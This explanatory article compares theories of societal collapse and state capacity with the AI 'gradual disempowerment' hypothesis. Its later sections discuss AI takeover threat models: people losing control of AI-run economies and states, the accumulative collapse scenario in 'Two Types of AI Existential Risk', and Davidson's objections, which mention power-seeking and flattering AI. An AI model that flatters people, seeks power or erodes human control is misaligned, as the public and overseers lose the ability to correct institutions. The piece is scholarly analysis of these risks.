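# Theories of societal collapse and the gradual loss of institutional capacity under AI

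## What collapse, institutional capacity and self-government mean

Societal collapse is the breakdown of a complex society. Its government loses control, its cities shrink, trade and specialised work decline, and the people who remain live in smaller and simpler groups. The Western Roman Empire and the Maya cities of Central America are the best-known examples. Archaeologists, historians and social scientists have offered many explanations, among them the rising cost of administration, rivalry within the elite and institutions that stop adapting. Some writers on artificial intelligence now use these explanations to judge scenarios in which AI weakens a society slowly, without an uprising by machines or a sudden seizure of power.

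Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their labour and judgement. Writers who cite the history of collapse use it to argue that slow internal processes have left societies unable to govern themselves before, and that AI could start similar processes.

Whether the history can establish that depends on what collapse means. The word covers several different losses, and a society can suffer one without the others.

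### Complexity and collapse

The usual starting point is *The Collapse of Complex Societies* by the American archaeologist Tainter (1988), which treats collapse as a political process and defines it as the "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". A level is established if the society had held it, or been climbing towards it, for more than one or two generations, so the short-lived Carolingian Empire of early medieval Europe counts only as a failed attempt at empire-building. The loss is rapid if it happens within a few decades, and significant if it removes a substantial part of the political structure. Tainter calls anything slower or less severe weakness or decline.

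Complexity here means the number of specialised roles, levels of hierarchy, rules and information flows that a society maintains. According to figures Tainter cites, a hunter-gatherer society has at most a few dozen distinct social positions, while modern European censuses list between 10,000 and 20,000 occupations and an industrial society may contain over a million kinds of social position in all. Tainter divides complexity into inequality and heterogeneity. Inequality is the difference in people's rank and access to resources. Heterogeneity is the number of different parts a society has and the way its people spread across them. The two don't always rise together, and in early civilisations inequality tended to start high and then fall as heterogeneity grew.

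Since all societies sit on one continuous scale, any of them can collapse. A farming village whose people give up settled life and return to foraging has collapsed, just as Rome did. The signs are much the same at every size: fewer ranks and trades, weaker central control, less monument building, smaller flows of goods and information, and a smaller territory under one authority. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, still uses this list and treats a steep decline in these features as the practical signal of collapse. One can accept this definition and still reject Tainter's causal theory, in which each extra layer of complexity eventually brings a smaller return.

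In *Collapse*, the geographer Jared Diamond (2011) defines the term as a drastic fall in population "and/or" in political, economic or social complexity, over a considerable area and for a long time. This definition includes a society that loses most of its people but keeps its institutions, which Tainter's would exclude. Diamond also requires the reduced state to last, whereas Tainter requires the fall to be fast. Diamond's clearest case, which meets every criterion, is medieval Greenland, where the Norse starved, died in fighting or left until nobody remained.

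Diamond concedes that the line between a collapse and a bad decline is arbitrary. He classes some events as milder declines, such as conquest by a close neighbour (if the region as a whole keeps its population and complexity) or the overthrow of one governing elite by another.

### When only the state goes

Political scientists use the narrower term "state collapse" when a government no longer has any meaningful ability to make binding rules, control the means of violence or collect taxes. The term describes what has happened to one organisation, so it doesn't imply any change in population, language or local trade.

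In *Goliath's Curse*, the social scientist Kemp (2025) defines state collapse as a government falling apart. An economy can also collapse by itself, as in his example of the Great Depression of the 1930s, and so can a population. He speaks of societal collapse only when these structures crumble together, fairly quickly and for good. Using a dataset of more than 300 states over five thousand years, Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and he finds that most states in history ended without a societal collapse. Because states end routinely and societal collapse is fairly rare, an explanation that fits one may fit the other badly.

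### Institutional capacity

A government can also weaken greatly without disappearing. Institutional capacity is the ability of public institutions to decide, raise revenue, administer and enforce. Political scientists mostly study it as state capacity, which *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) divides into three parts.

Fiscal capacity, which Hanson and Sigman call extractive capacity, is the ability to raise revenue from a population. Officials have to reach people, keep records on them, hand the money over honestly and pursue those who don't pay. Administrative capacity is the ability to make policy, deliver services and regulate commerce, which requires competent staff and good information. Coercive capacity is the ability to defend borders, keep order and make people obey the law. These capacities support one another, since armies need tax revenue and tax collectors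 need some force behind them. Hanson and Sigman estimated capacity for countries around the world from 1960 to 2015 and found the three strongly interrelated.

These definitions separate capacity from the choice to use it, so a government that could run a national health service and decides against it loses no capacity. They also exclude citizens' power to push back and what the sociologist Michael Mann called despotic power, the range of things rulers may do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. A capacity score therefore measures how well a state can carry out decisions, regardless of who makes them.

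### Legitimacy and self-government

Legitimacy is the belief, among the population and the elite, that the existing rule is proper. Tainter thinks every hierarchy has to keep maintaining this belief, partly through ceremony and ideology and partly by providing real goods. The belief gradually weakens when a government stops meeting its population's demands, which the political scientist David Easton called output failure. Force can replace only part of this belief, and doing so takes a lot of resources.

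Scholars disagree about whether the definition of a state should include legitimacy. *Statebuilding without Nation-building?* (2009) divides the literature on state collapse into an "institutional" and a "legitimacy" approach. If a state is only its apparatus, it survives as long as the apparatus runs, but if it also consists of a shared belief in its legitimacy, fully staffed ministries are poor evidence that it is functioning well.

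Self-government is the ability of a society's members to steer and correct the institutions that rule them. Przeworski, in *Democracy and the Limits of Self-Government* (2010), traces the ideal to the founding of modern representative institutions and, before that, to Rousseau. According to this ideal, people are free when they are bound only by laws they have chosen. No large country has lived up to it. Przeworski lists among the recurrent failings of democracies that they cannot make people feel that taking part has any effect, and cannot ensure that governments do what they are supposed to do. Self-government is therefore better understood as a matter of degree.

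Przeworski, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, sets a lower bar, counting a regime as democratic if and only if people are free to choose their governments and to remove them. That is a good test for democracy but an incomplete one for self-government. Voters might replace every minister and find taxes, policing and benefits running exactly as before, because elections no longer affect who or what makes those decisions.

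Legitimacy and self-government can each exist without the other. The subjects of a sacred king may think his rule entirely proper even though they have no way to change it. Citizens may despise a government they are about to vote out.

### Three cases

The distinctions are easiest to test on societies that have lost one thing and kept another. Of the three cases here, Somalia after 1991 is real, and the other two are hypothetical, designed to isolate the relevant features.

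| | Somalia after 1991 | A bankrupt but responsive democracy | An efficient state its citizens cannot influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse, by Tainter's definition | Arguable | No | No |
| Collapse, by Diamond's definition | Yes | No, unless the losses are drastic and long | No |
| State collapse | Yes | No | No |
| Institutional capacity | Gone at the centre | Fiscal part badly damaged | High |
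| Self-government | Possibly higher than before, locally | Intact | Close to nil |

Civil war ended both Mohamed Siad Barre's dictatorship and Somalia's central government in 1991. This was clearly state collapse, and Diamond lists Somalia among present-day collapses. The case fits Tainter's definition less neatly because the independent Somali state dated only from 1960, barely long enough for its level of complexity to count as established.

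The population survived the state's collapse, and many people were better off. Kemp reports that within a decade maternal deaths had fallen by 30 per cent, infant mortality by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent, though school enrolment and adult literacy got worse. He concludes that Somalia did better without a state. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a comparison with so brutal a regime, but most indicators also improved relative to Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia, which supports it. He adds that local militias and governments proved more responsive than Barre had been. If that is right, ordinary people gained a little influence over whoever governed them even as the central state lost all its capacity.

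An older example comes from ancient China, and Tainter lists it as a collapse. In 771 BC the last king of the Western Chou (Zhou) dynasty died in battle and northerners sacked his capital. His successors reigned for another five centuries as figureheads while regional states fought one another. Confucius wrote in those centuries, and rival schools of philosophy multiplied during the worst of the disorder. The state of Ch'in (Qin) reunified the country by conquest in 221 BC. Reunification was a recovery in complexity, but complexity does not measure whether the conquered had any say in it.

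The bankrupt democracy reverses the Somali pattern. Suppose a parliamentary state borrows too much, defaults, cuts salaries and closes offices. The Niskanen Center's *The numbers show governments that follow the law are actually stronger* counts collecting taxes, managing the budget and paying debts as parts of fiscal capacity, so this state has lost some. But the voters vote the government out, and the next one rewrites the tax law along the lines they voted for. Courts still sit and police still patrol. Most of Tainter's signs of collapse are missing, because the ministries and professions all remain, though they are smaller.

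Diamond's definition also excludes a short crisis. RealKM's *Collapse* quotes him as saying that most people wouldn't call the American downturn of 2008 a collapse. Whether a long crisis counts depends on his wording. In the transcript of the OER Project's short teaching video *Collapse*, he defines collapse as a big decrease in population or in the standard of living, over a large area and a long time. A deep enough depression would meet this definition even if every institution survived.

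Now suppose a state collects taxes on time, keeps clinics open and streets safe, and issues building permits in a day, but its citizens no longer have any way to change what it does. Elections may have stopped, or they may continue but change nothing, while officials answer complaints politely without revising any decisions.

This is not a collapse by Tainter's definition, because the roles, ranks and rules are all in place, and central control and the flow of information may well have increased. Posts filled by software would presumably still count, though Tainter had no reason to consider the question in 1988. It is not a collapse by Diamond's definition either, because nobody has died or left and the economy is as complex as before. Even if a new elite has pushed out the old one, Diamond counts that among the milder declines. It is also not state collapse, because rule-making, force and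 taxation all still work. Kemp calls a set of hierarchies through which some people dominate others a "Goliath", and this one would not have collapsed, because its hierarchies would remain strong.

There are two reasons to doubt that such a state could last. First, Tainter, following Easton, holds that a regime will fail if its popular support drops below some minimum, however much force it uses. That would make the loss of self-government an early stage of collapse. But support depends heavily on what a government delivers, so a state that delivers may keep enough of it. Second, the Niskanen Center compares countries and finds that governments whose leaders break the rules tend to be weak, in democracies and autocracies alike. This is some evidence that capable states are usually constrained. But the finding is about lawfulness, and a state can follow its rules strictly even when nobody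 outside it can change them.

### Losing capacity and losing control over it

A tax office fails the public if it can no longer collect taxes because its records are out of date and its inspectors have left. It also fails the public if it collects all the tax owed but the public cannot change who pays or what the money is for. The first failure is a loss of capacity, which the bankrupt democracy has partly suffered. The second is a loss of control over capacity, which has happened in the efficient state.

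Theories of collapse are about the loss of institutional capacity, or of the population and social structure around it. The AI scenarios are mainly about the loss of control, which could happen even while AI raises capacity. Proof that administrative costs ruined Rome would therefore not, by itself, establish anything about a state that runs at low cost and ignores its citizens.

Applying the theories to AI therefore requires a further argument that links them to self-government. One possible argument is that lost capacity leads to lost control, because overstretched institutions hand AI systems the work they can't do themselves and later find that they can't take it back. The other is that something described in the collapse literature, such as rivalry within the elite or the loss of skill inside institutions, damages self-government directly, whether or not capacity falls. Past cases of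 weak institutions that gave decisions away and never recovered them would support the first argument. The second would need cases of societies that lost control while keeping their capacity. A catalogue of collapses is a poor place to look for these, because it would seldom include a society that kept its capacity.

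## How AI could weaken self-government step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how an ordinary country could turn into a highly capable state that ignores its citizens. They assume only that AI keeps improving in small steps and that companies, officials and consumers keep doing what benefits them. Their paper gave the hypothesis its name. The hypothesis had reached mainstream news by October 2026, when CBS News reported researchers' calls to prepare for gradual disempowerment now (*The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*).

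### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues apply the term "alignment" to whole societies as well as to AI systems. An economy or a government is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps.

1. Large societal systems are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so. Kulveit and colleagues add that they don't mean these systems are just, or that they satisfy everyone.
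2. People keep the systems aligned in two ways. They steer on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also steer without meaning to, because the systems can't run without their labour and judgement. In the United States about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so most firms have to attract human workers and please human customers. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.
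3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of steering weaken. A strike has no force when the employer can run the plant without the strikers, and a boycott has little when the boycotters have little money. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. AI could compete for those too.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively. Online platforms already test their content to find what keeps people hooked, and an AI system could search for psychological weaknesses far more thoroughly.
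5. The systems depend on one another, so damage spreads. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profit on lobbying for laws that let it replace more. Remedies can spread damage as well. A government that taxes AI firms and pays every citizen an income repairs the economy, but its citizens now depend on it while it no longer depends on them.
6. If enough systems drift in the same direction, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe, even though no AI system need have planned it.

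Most of the argument depends on how completely AI replaces human work. If people stayed indispensable for a few important tasks, they would keep some leverage, and the decline in self-government might stop well short of catastrophe. Early trends may not show where things are heading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence against the hypothesis.

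*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition makes it hard for people to refuse to hand decisions to AI. A firm that insists on checking every decision loses to one that doesn't, and workers stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. Such a team may win because it is faster, even if its work expresses different values from those of people working alone, so human influence could shrink while humans still hold the jobs.

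### A state that needs fewer people

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices, carry weapons and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this need does more than elections to keep states responsive, and that AI could reduce the need for people in all four roles.

Most governments rely largely on taxes from their citizens, which gives them a reason to keep citizens educated and productive. If AI did most of the work, governments could tax AI profits instead and would have much less reason to do this. The same thing already happens in rentier states, where most government income comes from sources such as oil rather than from taxing citizens' work.

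Automating administration appeals to governments because it is efficient. Software can process far more information than an official, put a new regulation into effect almost at once and apply it consistently, and it may cost less in the long run. Automation also gives rulers more control. Human officials take bribes and build private power bases, but they also sometimes object to orders they think are wrong. An AI system that worked as its operators intended would do none of these things, so a government that automated its offices to end corruption would also remove the officials who might object.

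A government's dependence on its army and police matters most when other checks on its power have failed. If it pushes these forces too far, or badly mistreats the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both restraints. They would also weaken the threat of revolt, since a government that can predict unrest may be able to stop it before it becomes a threat.

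The law depends on people at every stage, and officials use their own judgement when they apply a rule to a case. AI systems already draft contracts and analyse legal documents. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that they could come to draft statutes, interpret them and decide cases. This could remove human discretion and make the law so complicated that citizens would need an AI system to understand it.

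This list gives dependencies and reasons to end them, but it doesn't measure how far any state has gone in ending them. The four functions may change at different speeds. A country might automate its tax office decades before it trusts machines to put down a riot, and until then its soldiers could still refuse to do it. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that rivalry between states will push all of them the same way, because a country that keeps people in charge of its defence and economy may fall behind one that doesn't.

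In this account, the state needs the cooperation of fewer people, which weakens people's ability to bargain with it, even though the state loses no institutional capacity.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps better than today, but their share of influence keeps falling. In absolute disempowerment, they also struggle to secure basic needs or freedoms.

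In the economy, relative disempowerment would look like a boom. Output would grow quickly and people would share in it through investments or state payments, but a growing share of production would serve AI operations unrelated to what people want. Disempowerment would become absolute if AI systems outcompeted people for land, energy and raw materials, or if suppliers stopped making goods that only people need.

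Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. These peoples now have better tools for making traditional art and wider audiences for it, yet their cultures remain marginal within the countries they live in. Human culture as a whole could become similarly marginal next to a much larger culture produced by AI. If its loss of influence were absolute, AI systems would make culture mainly for one another and use it to manage people's behaviour.

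A relatively disempowered public might notice mostly improvements in its government. Crime and petty corruption would fall, services would get better, and elections would continue. But politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law says, and oversight boards would need more AI to review the AI they oversee. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would act mainly to preserve itself and would treat human participation as a security risk or a source of error.

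The term "relative disempowerment" understates the loss of self-government. Kulveit and colleagues use it for the milder form of disempowerment, but even there they assume that the police can prevent any meaningful protest and that votes barely affect decisions. The move from relative to absolute disempowerment makes people's lives much worse, but they already have little influence by then.

### Accumulated harms and a final shock

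Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a slow process, but one that ends abruptly. Most writing on existential risk from AI concerns what she calls decisive risk, in which a single superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from many AI systems wear down a society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

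She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", whose name comes from the harms it combines:

- Manipulation: AI assistants and fabricated media work on people's beliefs so effectively that rational public debate becomes almost impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals take over networked household devices and use them to attack infrastructure, small laboratories design dangerous pathogens, and people can no longer tell genuine documents from forgeries.
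- Surveillance and the erosion of trust: democracies adopt mass monitoring along with autocracies, and people censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching.
- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc.
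- Rights infringement: constant data collection and discriminatory profiling wear away privacy and free expression.

No single harm on the list would end a civilisation. In the scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that manipulation had already made unstable, and the crash sets off riots. Years of fabricated news have left people too distrustful to work together to restore order. AI systems make more errors as conditions become erratic, and the errors spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

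A healthy society corrects a disturbance before it spreads. In this scenario, each harm makes correction a little harder, so the next disturbance spreads further. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but the overall trend is still towards fragility. She doesn't estimate where the breaking point lies, and she says that models of this feedback still have to be built and checked against historical data. The figures for 2040 are part of the scenario, so they aren't evidence that it will happen.

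Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or ruling out recovery. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a modern collapse to spread widely, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because the world's economies recovered from the pandemic's disruption and the connections that spread a crisis can also carry help.

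### A system that works and a system that breaks

Only Kasirzadeh's endpoint resembles a historical collapse, because power, finance, health care and public order fail together and quickly. This fits Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid loss of complexity and, if the loss lasts, also fits Diamond's. At Kulveit's endpoint, the institutions still work and may be more complex than ever, but they no longer serve the people who live under them.

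The two accounts differ on the effects of AI surveillance. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, it makes a state harder to challenge. Kasirzadeh expects citizens to resist it, governments to respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions to weaken as the cycle continues. Both could be right about different countries, but evidence that surveillance makes states more stable would support *Gradual Disempowerment* and count against Kasirzadeh's scenario. Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that both accounts model only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance.

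In Kulveit's argument, collapse historically acted as a safeguard. Even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, and Kulveit and colleagues note that such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This limited how badly a system could treat its members and survive. A state that ran on AI might have no such limit, in which case part of the danger is that it would not collapse even if it treated people very badly.

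Both accounts make the further claim that the damage could be irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates people's current influence from their chance of ever regaining it, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if they have lost both. A public that has lost control of its government but could still realistically regain it would therefore not count as permanently disempowered. Most of the arguments in *Gradual Disempowerment* explain how people would lose influence. Its case that they could never recover it rests mainly on the systems reinforcing one another and on the end of effective protest.

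### Davidson's objections

The AI researcher Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the convincing versions of the hypothesis are really cases of misaligned AI, meaning systems that don't do what people want, or of power ending up with a small group of humans. He points out that people who no longer earn wages could still own capital and have AI invest it, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earn. He also argues that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would see their own disempowerment coming if they had truthful AI advisers, and that they are few enough to agree on stopping it. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment technically solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

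This matters a great deal for whether humanity keeps control of its future, but much less for self-government. Davidson accepts that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose labour had no economic value. Even if a few owners and officials kept their power, everyone else would lose the ability to correct the institutions that rule them.

He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, he argues, and an aligned AI might govern better, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a serious mistake. In a comment under Davidson's post, Kulveit asked whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, the humans in office end up approving decisions they don't really make. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. Kulveit also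 doubted that formal authority protects anyone, since Britain still collects taxes in the king's name although the king has almost no say in them. Another commenter thought this example proved the opposite, because Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual, unnoticed one.

People disagree about handing decisions over to AI because they apply different standards. Davidson asks whether the decisions are ones that people would have wanted. Self-government also requires that people can change them. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares this with electing representatives, which lets citizens hand over lawmaking without giving up democracy. That works only while enough people can still understand what the representatives do, criticise it and replace them. An AI government could make the decisions people would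 have wanted and still not meet the standard of self-government, if too few people could understand, criticise and replace it.

Davidson's most practical objection is that a coup may be over before anyone can react, but a gradual process gives people years to study it, with better AI to help them. He therefore thinks most of the work can wait. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders may see the problem and still not solve it. Some would accept a bargain that makes them powerful for a century and leaves everything to their AI systems afterwards, and each one who accepts puts pressure on the rest. Even leaders who want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should pass laws taxing AI use before they depend on revenue from AI, because by then they will have lost their incentive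 to act for citizens.

Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. Customers might prefer AI systems that flatter them, companies might stop selling candid ones, and governments might want systems that justify what they are already doing. Nobody would then give warnings, or the warnings would sound like attacks from a rival faction. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thought it a lesser threat than AI that seeks power. Even so, it weakens his argument about timing, because a slow problem is easier to handle only if somebody recognises it and can respond.

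### Institutions that were already weak

Sahoo, in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), describes how the ability to respond might disappear. Institutions begin to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People who no longer practise making decisions get worse at it, until they can't effectively challenge AI's decisions and the arrangement becomes permanent.

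According to another argument from 2026, most of this chain is right, but it begins earlier, with institutions and public understanding that were deteriorating before AI arrived. Their weakness is a precondition of disempowerment as well as a result, because a struggling institution delegates to AI sooner and a badly informed public is slower to notice. The argument challenges Kulveit and colleagues' claim that societal systems are fairly well aligned today, for which they give little evidence.

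The supporting evidence comes from the United States. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that majorities usually lost when economic elites or organised interests opposed them. Changes to education policy between 2012 and 2015 weakened the test-based system that had shown officials where pupils were falling behind. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults in the lowest literacy bands rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023.

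These findings are better evidence of a poor starting point than of a general decline. Gilens and Page found that the public had little influence over two decades, which doesn't establish that it once had more. They also found that the government served a minority quite effectively, so the problem was a lack of self-government rather than capacity. The literacy figures do show a decline, but reading skill is only an indirect measure of a population's ability to govern itself, and one country can't represent all countries.

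Kulveit's argument could still hold if people started with less influence, since they could lose what they had. Davidson's advice to wait is more vulnerable, because it relies on the same institutions to notice the problem and fix it. If the argument is right, it also supplies one of the links needed to apply theories of collapse to AI, by showing how lost capacity leads to lost control.

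## How collapse is studied and how far the record can be trusted

Anyone arguing that weak institutions lose control of their own decisions needs reliable evidence of how institutions weakened in the past. Researchers gather it by studying single societies closely, comparing hundreds of societies in a database, and simulating societies on a computer. Each method has its own weaknesses, most of which appear in research on the Classic Maya, whose cities in and around northern Guatemala emptied between about AD 750 and 950.

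### Case studies, databases and simulations

A case study can establish the order of events. Archaeologists who study the Maya, for example, date the last royal inscriptions, count the houses still occupied and estimate past rainfall from mineral deposits in caves. They can sometimes tell whether a drought came before a city failed, and whether a neighbouring city survived the same drought. But evidence from one region can't show how often drought causes cities to fail.

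Estimating that takes a database. The best known, Seshat, codes features of hundreds of past societies, such as population, levels of administration and the use of writing, so that researchers can compare them statistically. Coding loses most of the local detail, and a correlation across many societies doesn't reveal its cause. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviews the field that tests mathematical models of history on such data. It reports historians' objection that a handful of variables leaves out much of what explains an event, including coincidence.

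A simulation shows what would happen if a set of assumptions were true. *The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) simulates 20 farmers settling 1,000 hectares of empty land. The population grows at its maximum rate for 346 years. Then food runs short, and growth stops within about forty years. By then, about 13,500 people are eating two-thirds of the food they need, and life expectancy has fallen from 45 years to 30.

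Puleston and colleagues suggest using the model to check explanations of the Maya collapse, such as labour shortages or peasant revolt. In the model, hunger makes people poor, but the population then holds steady. Overpopulation would therefore explain the collapse only in combination with something else, such as a drought or a tax that hungry farmers couldn't pay.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022) simulates agrarian states across the Old World. In this model, an elite that outgrows the positions open to it can bring down a state from within. About 30 per cent of the simulated states ended this way, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. All the largest simulated empires fell to internal crisis, because few rivals were big enough to invade them. These figures can't prove that elite rivalry destroyed real empires, since the model assumes that mechanism,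 and a simulation of Tainter's theory of rising costs has the same limitation. But the model does predict that internal crises should matter most in very large states, which historians can check.

### Whether states become more fragile with age

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied the lifespans of states with survival analysis, a method that researchers normally use for human deaths or the failure of machines. The main quantity in it is the hazard rate, the risk that something which has lasted until now will end soon. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) defines it for people as the probability that a typical living individual will soon die. For states, one takes all those that reached a given age and works out what share of them ended in the following year. If S(t) is the share of states that last longer than t years,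 the hazard is

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

which is the rate at which states are ending at age t, divided by the share that still exist.

If states did not age, the hazard would be a constant, λ, and S(t) would equal e^(−λt). With a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year, 61 per cent of states would reach the age of 100 and 37 per cent the age of 200. A state that had lasted two centuries would be as likely to survive another century as a new state would be to survive its first. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years.

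Scheffer and colleagues found that, among 324 premodern states, the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last far longer than most. They found a similar pattern in Seshat's data. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the pattern also appeared in Europe, the early Americas and China. Kemp, who worked on the study, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that it held when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families lose power or quarrel over the succession.

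The rising risk could reflect a loss of resilience. Conquests, coups, droughts and earthquakes bring states down, but a young state may survive a shock that would destroy an old one. The dates alone can't establish this because they show when a state ended, not how severe the shock was. Scheffer and his co-authors propose several causes of growing fragility, including inequality, environmental damage and institutions that extract wealth for a few, but researchers can't test any of these using lifespans alone.

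Kemp's essay for the BBC also cites evidence that comes much closer to measuring resilience itself. Just before a collapse, the populations of Europe's first farmers and of the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts. This is weak evidence about the ageing of states, though, because the first European farmers had no states.

### Missing states and other explanations

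The same curve could appear even if states never aged. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand 2024) points out that a state which fell within a few years may have left too few traces for archaeologists to find. Historians may also have classed it as a revolt or an interlude, as they might with the eleven-year English Commonwealth. Because Seshat mostly samples once a century, a short-lived state can also begin and end between two samples.

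Wand's model assumes that every state faces the same constant risk, λs, throughout its life. The chance that a state gets into the database grows with the time t that it lasted, according to the formula 1 − e^(−λp·t). The recorded lifespans then follow the distribution

f(t) ∝ e^(−λs·t) × (1 − e^(−λp·t)).

Very short lifespans almost disappear from the record. A hazard rate calculated from the remaining lifespans therefore starts at zero, rises and levels off at λs, even though no state became more fragile.

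Wand compared this model with Scheffer's using the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit that accounts for the number of adjustable parameters. On the 324 states the two scored almost equally. On Seshat's data Scheffer's model did slightly better, but Wand's still fitted reasonably well. Wand chose the formula for missing states for its simplicity and doesn't claim to have refuted the ageing result. But if both models fit about equally well, we can't tell from the lifespans which is right.

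Other researchers have found that an empire's risk of collapse stays constant as it ages. An earlier study of about 40 ancient empires found this, and *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) reached the same result with 168. Those 168 empires lasted 298 years on average, with a standard deviation of 310. If the risk is constant, these two numbers should be equal, and a formal test found no significant departure from constant risk. Ciliberti notes that such a test can't prove the risk was constant.

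The remaining studies disagree even more:

- Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, finds that ancient civilisations had "Type I" survivorship, the human pattern, in which most deaths come late in life.
- *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* finds that the risk of destabilisation falls as a state gets older.
- *Cliophysics*, which covers modern and mainly African states, finds that many have a U-shaped risk, high just after they form and high again much later.
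- Roman describes the idea that whatever has lasted long can be expected to last longer still.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because unrest in a modern state and the fall of an ancient civilisation are different events. But it is not an established law that states weaken as they age.

### What counts as the end of a state

Scheffer's 324 states come from a dataset that Kemp (2024) describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. It includes only states that controlled more than one city and had institutions that could impose rules without relying on one ruler's charisma. The dates follow common expert opinion. Where experts disagreed, Kemp entered the earliest and latest credible dates, which can be far apart. For example, the end of the Byzantine Empire could be dated to the fall of Constantinople in 1453, the crusaders' sack of the city in 1204, or the loss of territory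 to the Caliphate in the seventh century.

Experts also use "end" for very different events. In Mycenaean Greece, government, writing and monumental building disappeared and the population shrank. In China, a coup might only put a new dynasty on the throne. Kemp says an ending in MOROS can be either kind of event, or a change of political form such as Rome's move from Republic to Empire.

When Augustus took power, Rome kept its army, taxes and provinces, and it probably governed the provinces better than before. But citizens lost most of the influence that elections and assemblies had given them. Self-government declined while institutional capacity survived, whereas in Mycenaean Greece the capacity itself disappeared. A hazard curve that combines such cases can't show whether older states were more likely to lose capacity or whether their citizens were more likely to lose control over it.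 Kemp wants future versions of the dataset to separate real collapses from changes of elite.

### Growth in scale and in information processing

Researchers can also use Seshat to study how societies become complex. Turchin and colleagues condensed 51 of its variables into nine characteristics. They found that a single scale of complexity accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation among 285 societies, because societies with large populations also tend to have officials, roads, writing and money.

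Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for a pattern in the variation this scale doesn't capture. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which cases differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most. This second direction accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation, but it separates size (population, territory, the population of the capital) from the means of processing information (writing, texts, money).

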